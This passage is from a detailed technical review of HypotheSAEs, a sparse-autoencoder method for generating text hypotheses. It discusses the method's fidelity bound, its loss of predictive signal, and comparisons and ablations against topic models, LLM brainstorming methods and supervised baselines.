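$\delta$ is zero if the description matches exactly the texts that activate the latent. The numerator uses the smaller of precision and recall because either one can be perfect for a wrong description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds only to pets. "Animal" has perfect recall, since everything that activates the unit is an animal, but it is too broad. "Dog" would have perfect precision but be too narrow. The denominator is the share of texts that don't match the description or the share that don't activate the latent, whichever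 is smaller. Most latents and concepts are rare, so the denominator is usually close to 1.

The proof compares averages over overlapping groups of texts. A false match is a text that fits the description but doesn't activate the latent, and a miss is a text that activates the latent but doesn't fit the description. $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

1. Compare the average outcome of the texts that match the description with that of the texts that activate the latent. Both groups contain the texts that do both. Beyond those, false matches make up a share $1-P$ of the first group, and misses make up a share $1-R$ of the second. The difference between the two averages is therefore
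$$y_{both}(P-R) + y_{false}(1-P) - y_{miss}(1-R),$$
where each $y$ is the average outcome of the texts named in its subscript. Every $y$ lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is largest when $y_{false}=1$ and $y_{miss}=0$. That leaves $y_{both}(P-R) + 1 - P$, which is at most $1-R$ if precision is the larger of the two and at most $1-P$ if recall is. In both cases the limit is $1-\min\{P,R\}$. Swapping the extremes gives the same limit in the negative direction.

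2. Now compare the texts that don't match with the texts that don't activate the latent. The same false matches and misses cause the difference, but they are usually a much smaller share of these groups. If $p$ is the denominator of $\delta$, each of these groups contains at least a share $p$ of all texts, while the groups in step 1 contain at most $1-p$. The limit from step 1 therefore shrinks by a factor of $(1-p)/p$.

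3. A separation score is the difference between the two kinds of average, so it can change by at most the sum of the two limits:
$$(1-\min\{P,R\})\left(1+\frac{1-p}{p}\right) = \frac{1-\min\{P,R\}}{p} = \delta.$$

Two lines of the published proof misprint a denominator, but this doesn't affect the result. The argument also works if the scores keep their signs, so if a latent's separation is larger than $\delta$, its description must predict in the same direction. For example, such a latent can't mark Republican speeches while its description marks Democratic ones.

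The bound is a worst case. When precision equals recall, a description loses the full $\delta$ only if every miss has an outcome of 1 and every false match has an outcome of 0 (or the reverse, for a latent that predicts low outcomes). In the headline data, every headline the description missed would have to win its pair, and every headline it wrongly matched would have to lose. Real errors are unlikely to be so perfectly correlated with the outcome.

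### What the bound guarantees in practice

Movva and colleagues give no numerical example, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.84, and the latent and its description are each absent from 95% of texts. Then $\delta = 0.16/0.95$, or about 0.17. If the latent's separation is 0.45, the description's separation must be at least 0.45 − 0.17 = 0.28. If the latent's separation is only 0.16, the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

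These numbers are realistic. Movva and colleagues selected 60 latents across their three real datasets, with a mean F1 of 0.84. Among their hypotheses, "criticizes the administration's handling of the Iraq war" had a separation of 0.45 between the parties, and the one about being surprised, shocked or unprepared had a separation of 0.16 between winning and losing headlines. These separations are for the descriptions rather than the latents, but they show the scale. Only one of the 15 significant headline hypotheses had a separation above 0.17. For clicks, the bound therefore offers almost no reassurance, and the evidence for a hypothesis has to come from the held-out test.

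Restaurant reviews are a better case. Ratings run from 1 to 5 stars, so we have to divide a difference in stars by four before applying the proposition. Reviews that mention food poisoning had ratings 2.32 stars lower than the rest, a difference of 0.58 on the 0-to-1 scale, far above 0.17.

The likely loss is much smaller than the worst case. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether the latent is active, so that false matches do no better than other texts without the latent, and misses do as well as other texts with it. With the same precision and recall, the description keeps about 83% of the latent's separation, so the separation of 0.45 falls to 0.37 and the separation of 0.16 falls to 0.13. A description can also predict better than its latent. If visitors respond to surprise itself and the latent detects it imperfectly, a language model that checks each headline for surprise may do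 better.

The pipeline chooses descriptions by F1, which weakens the guarantee because $\delta$ depends on the smaller of precision and recall. A description with an F1 of 0.84 can have perfect precision and a recall of only 0.72. In that case $\delta$ is about 0.29, and the guarantee for the latent with a separation of 0.45 drops from 0.28 to 0.16.

The choice of texts is the more serious problem. The proposition refers to precision and recall over the whole population, but the pipeline measures them on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 texts activate the latent, and the description fits 25 of those 30 and 2% of the other 970, or 19 texts. Its precision over the population is 25/44, or 0.57, so $\delta$ is about 0.45, and the proposition gives no guarantee even for the strong latent. The fidelity check would miss this low precision because its sample contains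 none of those 19 texts.

The sample can also make a description look worse than it is. A weakly activating headline may contain a little surprise, but the check counts it as an error if the description fits. The sample also leaves out texts with middling activations, where a yes-or-no match is hardest to define. The measured F1 is therefore useful for ranking candidate descriptions of one latent, but it shouldn't be used in the formula for $\delta$.

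Estimating precision, recall and the absence probabilities properly for the population would take almost no extra work. The final test already includes annotating thousands of ordinary held-out texts with every description. Running the encoder on the same texts shows which of them activate each latent, and comparing those activations with the annotations gives the estimates.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) later used a broader check in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which applied sparse autoencoders to seven datasets of feedback on pairs of responses, mostly written by chatbots. For each description, a language model judged which response in a pair fitted it better, or neither, on 300 random pairs where the latent was active. Fidelity was the correlation between these judgements and the activations. It averaged only 0.33, and on average 19.6 of 32 latents had a description with a statistically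 significant correlation. The researchers dropped the others from their analyses. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, so a description can pass without fitting closely. These figures are not comparable with an F1 of 0.84, because the data differ and the new check includes middling activations. But they suggest that a description that separates the extremes well may track the rest of the range only loosely. The check still leaves out pairs where the latent is inactive.

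The proposition also covers only one latent at a time, so it doesn't establish whether a description will be significant in the joint regression with 19 others. Movva and colleagues suspect that similar results hold for other measures, such as explained variance, but have not proved any.

### Better and worse descriptions of the same latents

Movva and colleagues tested whether a description's fidelity to its latent matters in practice. They took the 20 latents that the lasso selected on the Yelp reviews and had GPT-4o write ten descriptions of each, with different example texts every time. They scored the descriptions by F1 and kept the best and the worst for each latent. This gave two lists of 20 descriptions for the same latents, so any difference in prediction had to come from the wording. GPT-4o-mini then annotated all 10,000 held-out reviews with both lists.

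| | Best descriptions | Worst descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| R-squared of all 20 together | 0.76 | 0.61 |

For 17 of the 20 latents, the description with the higher F1 also predicted stars better, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

For one latent, the best description was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which had an F1 of 0.79 and by itself explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst was a vaguer phrase about the restaurant or its managers trying to deal with a complaint, which explained 0.3% and had no significant relation to the rating. Both phrases plausibly summarize reviews in which a customer argues with a manager about a bill. But the second also fits reviews by customers who were pleased with how the restaurant fixed a mistake, and these probably cancel out the angry ones. A researcher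 who saw only the second phrase would have concluded that the latent had produced no useful hypothesis about ratings.

Although an F1 of 0.53 makes the theoretical guarantee almost useless, the worst descriptions still kept four-fifths of the explained variation, probably in part because the Yelp hypotheses overlap heavily. Several concern bad service, so if one description misses some angry reviews, another is likely to catch them. The R-squared of the whole list can therefore stay high even when individual hypotheses are badly worded, but researchers will read and follow up the individual hypotheses.

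The experiment also exaggerates the benefit of the fidelity check in normal use, since nobody would deliberately choose the worst of ten descriptions. The realistic comparison is between the best of three descriptions and the first one written, and choosing the best of three made little difference in the tests described earlier. The check seems most useful for avoiding an occasional bad description.

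Movva and colleagues also measured fidelity by the R-squared between annotations and activations on 100 top-activating and 100 random texts. The latent is inactive on most random texts, so this measure does penalize a description that fits too many of them. The descriptions chosen this way were not significantly better or worse at predicting stars than those chosen by F1. The unrepresentative sample used to compute F1 undermines the guarantee, but it doesn't seem to lead to worse choices between candidates, at least on Yelp.

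Some latents may have no good short description, however many candidates the language model writes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when latents with related meanings were grouped and each group was described, 26 of 29 hypotheses were significant, compared with 9 of 20 based on single latents. One of the successful groups was about a model correcting itself in the middle of a thought, often with the word "Wait". A single latent for diplomatic words such as "alliance" and "cooperation" narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). Grouping may have made the descriptions more accurate, or the groups may have captured behaviour that is more common and so easier to detect in a sample of a given size.

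### Where the predictive signal is lost

A bad description is only one way to lose information between the text and the hypothesis. To compare the losses, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression at four points in the pipeline, using the 1,536-dimensional embedding, all the latents, the 20 selected latents, and the yes-or-no annotations from the 20 descriptions.

| Dataset | From embedding to all latents | From all latents to 20 | From 20 latents to 20 descriptions |
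|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | largest loss (0.08 AUC) | smaller | smaller |
| Yelp | little | little | largest loss (0.06 R-squared) |
| Congress | none | the only loss | none |

For the headlines, some of the information about clicks in the embeddings is already missing from the latents, before a language model describes them. Larger autoencoders didn't help, perhaps because 14,000 headlines are too few to train them. A supervised regression on the embeddings can still use this information, so it has access to predictors that the pipeline can't name.

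On Yelp, most of the loss comes at the last step, and Movva and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The descriptions may be imperfect, GPT-4o-mini may apply them badly, or a yes-or-no answer may be too crude. An activation can distinguish a mild complaint about a waiter from a furious one, while an annotation records only that there was a complaint, and that difference could easily change the rating by a star. Turning the activations into ones and zeros and refitting the regression would isolate the third cause. Any resulting drop in performance would not come from the wording of the descriptions. The proposition doesn't cover such a drop either, because it compares the description with a latent that is already yes-or-no.

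Replacing latents with their descriptions did not reduce predictive accuracy on the congressional speeches. Movva and colleagues take this as a sign of very high fidelity, which is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because some descriptions could have predicted worse than their latents and others better, leaving the total unchanged. Cutting 4,096 latents to 20 did reduce accuracy. This is the most encouraging kind of loss, because it suggests that the data contain more than 20 distinct predictors and that a longer list would include some of them.

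Researchers can use the comparison to decide what to fix. A loss at the first step calls for more texts or a different autoencoder, a loss at the second for more hypotheses, and a loss at the third for better descriptions or annotations. Even if the descriptions predict about as well as the embeddings, the dataset may contain something the embeddings missed, so Movva and colleagues go too far in suggesting that there may then be nothing more to find.

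In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, the latents kept on average 84% of the embeddings' improvement over random guessing across the feedback datasets, but the share varied widely. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, the AUC was 0.674 with embeddings of the responses and 0.671 with latents. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the AUC was 0.647 with embeddings and 0.587 with latents. A language model fine-tuned on the full HH-RLHF conversations reached 0.789, so more was lost there by using embeddings than by the autoencoder.

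## Comparisons with topic models and language-model brainstorming

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC on six datasets. BERTopic clusters texts by subject, NLParam describes the units of a network trained to predict the outcome, and HypoGeniC uses a language model to brainstorm hypotheses. For three of the datasets, the researchers built the outcome themselves, so they knew which predictors a method should find.

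### Tests with planted answers

The first dataset has 11,979 Wikipedia articles, which Wikipedia's editors had sorted into 69 narrow categories. In the Wiki-5 test, Movva and colleagues set the outcome to 1 for articles in the five most common categories and to 0 for all others. Those five categories are episodes of *The Simpsons*, Atlantic tropical cyclones, roads in the northeastern United States, battles since 1800, and musicians and musical groups, and together they cover 15% of the articles. Wiki-15 uses the 15 most common categories, which cover 35%. The Bills test applies the same method to 20,834 bills from the US Congress from 2007 to 2017. Its five most common topics, out of 70, include the tax code and cover 24% of the bills.

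The methods receive only the texts and the outcome. They must identify the several unrelated groups within the positive texts and describe each one. A text about an episode of *The Simpsons* has nothing in common with one about a hurricane, so a method that looks for a feature shared by all the positive texts won't find one.

Each method produced as many hypotheses as there were planted topics. GPT-4o-mini annotated 2,000 held-out texts for each hypothesis, and Movva and colleagues computed how strongly each hypothesis correlated with each topic. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of hypotheses and topics with the highest total correlation. One-to-one pairing penalizes repetition. If a method returns two hypotheses about highways and none about battles, one highway hypothesis is paired with roads, and the other may be paired with battles, with a correlation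 close to zero.

The comparisons used three scores. F1 measures how well the annotations for a hypothesis agree with membership of its topic, averaged over the hypothesis-topic pairs. Similarity is GPT-4o's rating of the hypothesis and topic phrases as the same (1), related (0.5) or unrelated (0). AUC measures how well all the annotations together predict the outcome.

| Test and score | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
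|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5, F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wiki-5, similarity | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wiki-5, AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wiki-15, F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Wiki-15, similarity | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Wiki-15, AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills, F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Bills, similarity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bills, AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

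Scores on Wiki-5 varied widely around the average of 0.58. The hypothesis about *Simpsons* episodes scored 0.92. "Is about a New York State Route" scored 0.71, because the planted topic also includes roads in neighbouring states. "Is about a historical battle" scored 0.36, because it also fits battles before 1800. GPT-4o judged the hypothesis about hurricanes and tropical storms to be the same as its planted topic, yet its F1 was 0.52, probably because many of the storms it matched were not in the Atlantic. The similarity score is therefore a fairly loose measure of agreement. The Wiki-5 autoencoder had 32 latents for 69 categories, so some latents had to cover more than one category, which may explain why several hypotheses were too broad.

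The abstract reports a lead of at least 0.06 in F1 over the best rival, averaged across datasets. The lead over BERTopic was 0.10 on Wiki-5, 0.07 on Wiki-15 and 0.02 on Bills. On Wiki-5, BERTopic produced repetitive results about state highways and missed the battles. On Bills, it scored higher on similarity, 0.88 to 0.78. Each Bills score averages only five pairs and has no error range, so the two methods are best considered tied on that dataset.

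NLParam and HypoGeniC did much worse. On Wiki-5, each returned at least two hypotheses unrelated to any planted topic. The way the outcome was built probably hurt both methods. NLParam's units only have to predict the outcome, so a single unit can respond to both hurricanes and highways, a combination no sensible phrase describes. HypoGeniC relies on a language model to find a pattern in a handful of examples, but a few positive articles from five unrelated categories have no common pattern.

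These tests suit methods that sort texts by subject, because every planted predictor is a subject and every article belongs to exactly one category, as BERTopic assumes. Beating BERTopic on Wikipedia is therefore impressive. The win over HypoGeniC there is weaker evidence of an advantage on an outcome such as clicks, which may depend on tone and phrasing.

Movva and colleagues also adjusted one setting using their knowledge of the planted topics, which a researcher with real data would not have. For Wikipedia and Bills, they widened the range of strongly activating examples so that the descriptions would be about as specific as those topics. They liken this to choosing BERTopic's minimum cluster size, but they chose that size by trying six values and keeping the one that best predicted the validation outcomes, which requires no knowledge of the topics. They give no scores for the default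 range, and the small lead on Bills might disappear with that range. The leads of 0.3 or more over NLParam and HypoGeniC are probably too large to depend on this one setting.

### Headlines, reviews and speeches

On the three real datasets, each method produced 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini annotated the held-out headline pairs, Yelp reviews and chunks of speeches from the 109th Congress (2005 to 2007) for every hypothesis. For each method, Movva and colleagues then counted the hypotheses that were significant in a joint regression.

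| Significant out of 20 (prediction with all 20) | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp (R-squared) | Congress (AUC) | Total significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

The advantage is largest on the headlines and modest on Yelp. BERTopic produced only one significant hypothesis on the headlines, which is to be expected because it sorts texts by subject and both headlines in a pair usually share a topic.

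HypotheSAEs finds more hypotheses that each add predictive power than the other methods do, but its best individual hypotheses are only about as predictive as theirs. On the headlines, its best hypothesis has an AUC of 0.58 when used alone, compared with 0.59 for BERTopic, 0.58 for HypoGeniC and 0.57 for NLParam. On the speeches, its best hypothesis reaches 0.63, compared with 0.62 for HypoGeniC.

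The following table shows similar hypotheses side by side with their separation scores. Positive scores indicate more clicks for headlines and Republican speakers for speeches. A dash means the method had no similar significant hypothesis.

| HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headlines** | | | |
| asks the reader a direct question (−0.12) | – | poses a rhetorical question (−0.12) | poses a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader (−0.11) |
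| refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared (0.16) | – | has an element of surprise (0.14) | – |
| emphasizes a video (0.13) | emotional reactions to short videos (0.15) | – | – |
| evokes discomfort or embarrassment (0.16) | – | – | – |
| addresses collective human responsibility (−0.13) | – | – | – |
| – | – | uses puns or wordplay (−0.09) | – |
| **Speeches** | | | |
| discusses illegal immigration (0.15) | immigration and border security (0.13) | – | national security and immigration enforcement (0.18) |
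| mentions or proposes reforms (−0.17) | – | – | government inefficiencies or calls for reform (−0.27) |
| criticizes the handling of the Iraq war (−0.45) | oversight of defense contracting in Iraq (−0.33) | – | – |
| criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy (−0.44) | – | – | – |
| – | the Darfur conflict (−0.30) | – | – |
| – | – | emotional or dramatic language (−0.23) | – |

NLParam also produced two of the best-known findings from HypotheSAEs, that surprise attracts clicks and that questions put readers off, and HypoGeniC produced the one about questions. Counting loose matches across the full lists, six of the 15 significant headline hypotheses from HypotheSAEs have a counterpart from another method. The other nine include hypotheses about photographs, environmental issues, politicians and people confronting offensive behaviour. Ten of the 15 speech hypotheses have a counterpart, which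 leaves 14 of the 30 with no match from any other method. The comparison with HypoGeniC is the only real test of brainstorming here, and about 25 of the 30 have no clear counterpart among its hypotheses.

Another reader would count somewhat differently. A more serious limitation is that the published lists contain only significant hypotheses. HypoGeniC also proposed 17 hypotheses about headlines and 15 about speeches that were not significant. Some of these may have expressed the same ideas in vaguer words or overlapped with others on its list, so an idea missing from the list may still have come up in the brainstorming.

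The other three methods also found predictors that HypotheSAEs did not. The clearest case is on Yelp, where all three found that complaints about waiting times go with low ratings, but none of the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs mentions waiting. The lasso may have excluded a latent for slow service because it selected several latents for bad service in general.

### Hypotheses that restate the outcome

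Yelp is also the only dataset where another method predicted the outcome better than HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC's 20 hypotheses explained 78% of the variation in stars, and those from HypotheSAEs explained 76%. HypoGeniC did better because one of its hypotheses, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explained 67% by itself. Annotating a review for overall disappointment is much the same task for GPT-4o-mini as guessing its rating, so a restaurant owner would learn from this hypothesis only that disappointed customers give fewer stars.

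Movva and colleagues point out that their own hypotheses are more specific, such as mentions of food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices. Reviews that mention food poisoning have far lower ratings than the rest, but they are so rare that this hypothesis explains only 2% of the variation in ratings. A vague restatement of the rating can therefore have a higher R-squared than a specific complaint, so R-squared is a poor guide to which list is more useful.

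The contrast is not quite as sharp as they suggest. HypotheSAEs' list also contains near-restatements of the outcome, such as "mentions mediocrity or averageness of food or experience" and a hypothesis about enthusiastic exclamation marks. HypoGeniC's list also contains specific complaints about slow service and cold or badly cooked food.

The Yelp lists also show that a count of significant hypotheses can include repeated ideas. Six of the 15 from HypotheSAEs concern bad service or badly behaved staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". With 10,000 held-out reviews, even near-paraphrases can each add enough information to pass the test. A reader would probably count about ten separate ideas among the 15. Several of BERTopic's 12 are general complaints about food divided by cuisine, with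 separate hypotheses for sushi, Chinese dishes, pasta and pizza.

### Ratings by researchers

A statistically significant hypothesis isn't necessarily worth pursuing, so Movva and colleagues asked three computational social scientists, none of them an author, to rate the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. They left out Yelp to save the raters time. The raters saw the hypotheses from all four methods in random order and answered two yes-or-no questions about each, with the majority answer taken as the result. A hypothesis was helpful if it improved their understanding of what predicts the outcome and they would want to explore it further. It was interpretable if its meaning was clear and they could apply it to new texts without much subjective judgement.

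Of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 24 were helpful, 29 were interpretable, and 23 were both. BERTopic came second with 7 that were both.

The gap between 23 and 7 comes mostly from the statistical test, because only significant hypotheses went to the raters. BERTopic had 11 significant hypotheses on these two datasets, and 64% of them passed the rating, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs. Two more passes would have given BERTopic the higher rate. The ratings show that researchers find most of the long list from HypotheSAEs helpful, but they are weak evidence that a typical hypothesis from HypotheSAEs is better than a typical one from BERTopic. The raters also did not have to say whether a hypothesis was new to them, and a familiar one could still count as helpful.

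### How fair the comparison was

Movva and colleagues limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training texts, a number chosen to allow each method up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs. This was a tenth of the training reviews on Yelp and less than a fifth of the speech chunks on Congress, so more data might have helped both methods there. But the limit can't explain HypotheSAEs' largest lead, which was on the headlines, because all 8,800 training pairs fitted within it. The limit is also well above the number of texts used in the methods' published experiments, which was at most 4,748 for NLParam and 200 for HypoGeniC. Movva and colleagues do not report running HypotheSAEs on the same 20,000 reviews and speech chunks, which would have shown how much of its lead on Yelp and Congress came from extra data.

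The choice of language model is a bigger problem. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for HypotheSAEs, BERTopic and NLParam. HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o-mini, because it relies on one model for both proposing and scoring, and its code uses GPT-4o-mini by default. A weak model probably hurts HypoGeniC's results more, because the model has to come up with the patterns itself, while in HypotheSAEs it only has to describe patterns that the lasso has already selected. At the rates implied by the published cost table, using GPT-4o throughout would have cost close to $200 for a run on Congress, against a limit of about $65. Using it only for the proposals would have been much cheaper.

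Sengupta and colleagues built ExperiGen, which uses separate models to propose and test hypotheses. They varied only the proposing model and measured accuracy on texts from a different source or period than the training data. On deceptive hotel reviews, accuracy rose from 60.7% with a small Qwen3 model to 70.8% with GPT-4o and 73.1% with OpenAI's o3. On headlines, accuracy with the same three models was 60.3%, 67.1% and 70.2%. These gains are larger than the gap in AUC between HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on the headlines, though accuracy and AUC are different measures.

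The main measure also favours methods that avoid overlap. In a joint regression, a broad hypothesis such as "overall disappointment" accounts for some of the variation that specific ones would otherwise explain, so HypoGeniC's restatements make its better hypotheses less likely to pass. The lasso in HypotheSAEs and BERTopic removes much of the overlap before the test, but HypoGeniC has no such step. The measure is reasonable because researchers want distinct findings, but a simple fix, having HypoGeniC propose 100 hypotheses and using a lasso to choose 20, might close part of the gap.

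Movva and colleagues tuned the autoencoder sizes and BERTopic's cluster size separately for each dataset, using the validation texts, but ran NLParam and HypoGeniC mostly on default settings.

### Newer brainstorming methods

Two comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to HypotheSAEs. Sengupta and colleagues tested ExperiGen against HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on eight text tasks and two image tasks. By default, all three methods used the same open model, Qwen3-32B, to propose hypotheses, which removes the disadvantage HypoGeniC had in the original comparison. For the text tasks, the table gives the number of significant hypotheses, then the accuracy of predictions made from them. The last column is GPT-4o's accuracy when reasoning about each text without hypotheses or examples.

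| Task | Training texts or pairs | Significant: ExperiGen / HypotheSAEs / HypoGeniC | Accuracy (%): ExperiGen / HypotheSAEs / HypoGeniC | GPT-4o alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | 1,600 | 18 / 8 / 6 | 78.0 / 62.9 / 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Headlines | 700 | 21 / 12 / 3 | 70.0 / 61.9 / 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Posts showing stress | 1,000 | 16 / 6 / 4 | 74.0 / 60.9 / 64.2 | 63.4 |
| AI-written stories | 800 | 14 / 5 / 3 | 88.8 / 76.9 / 87.0 | 79.0 |
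| Persuasive arguments | 750 | 17 / 7 / 5 | 94.0 / 87.1 / 93.0 | 83.2 |
| Persuasive tweets | 5,000 | 19 / 12 / 3 | 67.0 / 54.1 / 60.3 | 60.5 |
| Persuasive Reddit replies | 4,000 | 16 / 8 / 4 | 77.5 / 59.2 / 61.0 | 65.0 |
| Congress | 40,000 | 20 / 12 / 5 | 79.4 / 73.9 / 72.6 | 73.7 |

Over the eight tasks, ExperiGen produced 141 significant hypotheses, HypotheSAEs 70, and HypoGeniC 33. HypotheSAEs again beats HypoGeniC by about two to one, which is useful support for the original result because it comes from a rival group.

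HypoGeniC is more accurate than HypotheSAEs on every text task except Congress, which has by far the most training data. GPT-4o with no hypotheses is also more accurate than HypotheSAEs on six of the eight. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of hypotheses. Sengupta and colleagues made predictions in two ways and reported the better one. One was a regression on annotations. In the other, a language model read the text with the three most relevant hypotheses, so it could also use its own knowledge of what deceptive reviews or good arguments look like.

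Most of these training sets are tiny for an autoencoder. The HypotheSAEs documentation suggests 64 latents for about 1,000 texts, but on most tasks Sengupta and colleagues tried settings with either 4,096 latents or 288 split across two networks. The poor accuracy on small datasets may therefore be due to oversized networks as well as the method itself.

The counts also warrant some caution. ExperiGen revises a hypothesis after each failed test and keeps only those that eventually pass, whereas HypotheSAEs proposes a fixed number once, without revision. A dozen significant hypotheses about headlines from HypotheSAEs is also surprisingly many for a test set of 700 pairs, given that Movva and colleagues found 15 with 4,400 pairs. For Congress, Sengupta and colleagues report the number of valid hypotheses inconsistently, as 20, 12 and 5 in one place and 22, 15 and 5 in another.

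Feedback from the tests seems to account for much of ExperiGen's advantage. In an experiment with a shorter version of the search, Sengupta and colleagues had ExperiGen generate the same number of hypotheses all at once, without feedback from earlier results, and the number of significant hypotheses about headlines fell from 18 to 10. When the proposing model was given only a description of the dataset's columns, without example headlines, it still produced five significant hypotheses. Some useful information about clickbait evidently comes from the model's training, but most of the significant hypotheses required examples.

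ExperiGen can also test hypotheses about information that a text embedding does not contain. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to change their opinion, it found that the first reply to a post changes the poster's opinion 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later replies. No latent can represent the order of replies, because it is not in the text of any single reply. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. Five professors also gave 25 ratings to ExperiGen's hypotheses about Reddit, and in 76% of the ratings they recommended pursuing the hypothesis as a research project. They did not rate any hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, so their ratings can't be compared with the earlier ones.

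The other comparison looks even worse for HypotheSAEs. In *HypoForge*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that improves its own written instructions for proposing hypotheses. They used half of 13 HypoBench tasks to develop the instructions and the other half to evaluate the system. Each task has a list of reference hypotheses, and a method's score is the share it recovers. All the systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 language model.

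| Method | Share of reference hypotheses recovered | Quality score from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| HypoForge | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Prompting with a few examples | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Prompting without examples | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| HypotheSAEs | 0.21 | 0.58 |

A single prompt recovered more than twice as many reference hypotheses as HypotheSAEs. One likely reason is that the datasets are too small to learn good latents from. Six of the 13 real and artificial tasks have only 200 texts, three more have fewer than 400, and the largest have 1,750. HypotheSAEs normally scores each description on 200 texts that activate the latent, which would be the whole dataset in the smallest tasks.

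The score also favours brainstorming. A language model given no worked examples recovered about half of the reference hypotheses, so many of them must already be plausible to a language model. A method that finds a real predictor outside the reference list gets no credit. The quality score has a similar bias, because a language model rates each hypothesis for properties such as causal plausibility, and HypoForge develops its instructions by maximising that same score. Qian and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that prompting is the better choice for a few hundred texts, but little evidence about whether brainstorming finds what an autoencoder finds in 100,000 texts.

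A stronger test of brainstorming with current models would give a long-context model the same large dataset that HypotheSAEs uses. The 8,800 training pairs contain 17,600 headlines. At about 20 tokens each, they total roughly 350,000 tokens and would fit in the million-token input that some models now accept. The model could read every pair and its outcome and propose 100 hypotheses, and a lasso could then select 20. Movva and colleagues did not try anything like this in 2025, and ExperiGen shows its proposing model only five example texts at a time. The 200,000 Yelp reviews, at roughly 25 million tokens, would still be far too long for one prompt.

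## Comparisons with supervised regression

HypotheSAEs differs from BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC in several ways, so its better results don't show that the sparse autoencoder is responsible. Movva and colleagues therefore ran three ablations. Each replaced the latents with numbers from a more ordinary supervised model, then used the same procedure to describe those numbers and test the descriptions on held-out texts.

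### Replacing the autoencoder

The simplest ablation ran the lasso directly on the embedding and kept 20 of its 1,536 numbers. Another first used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the 1,536 numbers with 256 weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation between texts as possible, then used the lasso to select 20 of the 256. The last, called the bottleneck, trained a small network to predict the outcome from the embedding through a single layer of 20 units, and described all 20 units.

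| Source of the 20 features | Significant hypotheses | Mean predictiveness | Mean fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 45 of 60 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Raw embedding | 30 of 60 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 23 of 60 | 0.697 | 0.547 |
| Bottleneck | 27 of 60 | 0.699 | 0.640 |

The 60 hypotheses consist of 20 each for headlines, Yelp reviews and congressional speeches. Predictiveness is how well the 20 hypotheses for a dataset together predict its outcome. The reported score is the average of the AUCs for headlines and speeches and the R-squared for reviews.

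The autoencoder produced 50% more significant hypotheses than the best ablation, and its descriptions fit much better, but its lead in prediction was only 0.011 on average. It adds a longer list of distinct predictors that people can name, but hardly any predictive power. The difference could be somewhat larger on one dataset, but not dramatically larger unless another dataset favored the ablation.

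The fidelity scores for the ablations are very low. A description that fitted all 200 texts in the fidelity check would have an F1 of 0.67, and the average description in every ablation scored lower. Some of the gap may come from the procedure, which was designed for latents. It contrasts strong activations with weak ones, which makes sense for latents because their activations are zero or positive, but a value in an embedding can also be negative, and the texts at its negative end may have something in common too.

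These badly fitting descriptions predict almost as well as the good ones because the final test uses only the descriptions. Suppose an embedding number responds to complaints, sushi and long sentences. A language model might describe it as "expresses dissatisfaction", which fits the number badly but predicts star ratings very well. Movva and colleagues report that the ablations tended to give generic descriptions like this. Several generic descriptions in one list will overlap, which would explain why the ablations lost many significant hypotheses but little accuracy.

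Like the sparse autoencoder, PCA ignores the outcome, and Peng and colleagues note that it gives the best possible reconstruction for a linear autoencoder of a given size. Yet PCA produced the fewest significant hypotheses, so training to reconstruct the embedding is not enough by itself. The most likely explanation for the difference is sparsity. In PCA, every component contributes to every text, so nothing pushes a component towards a single concept. None of the ablations used random latents, which would have been a stricter test of whether the training matters.

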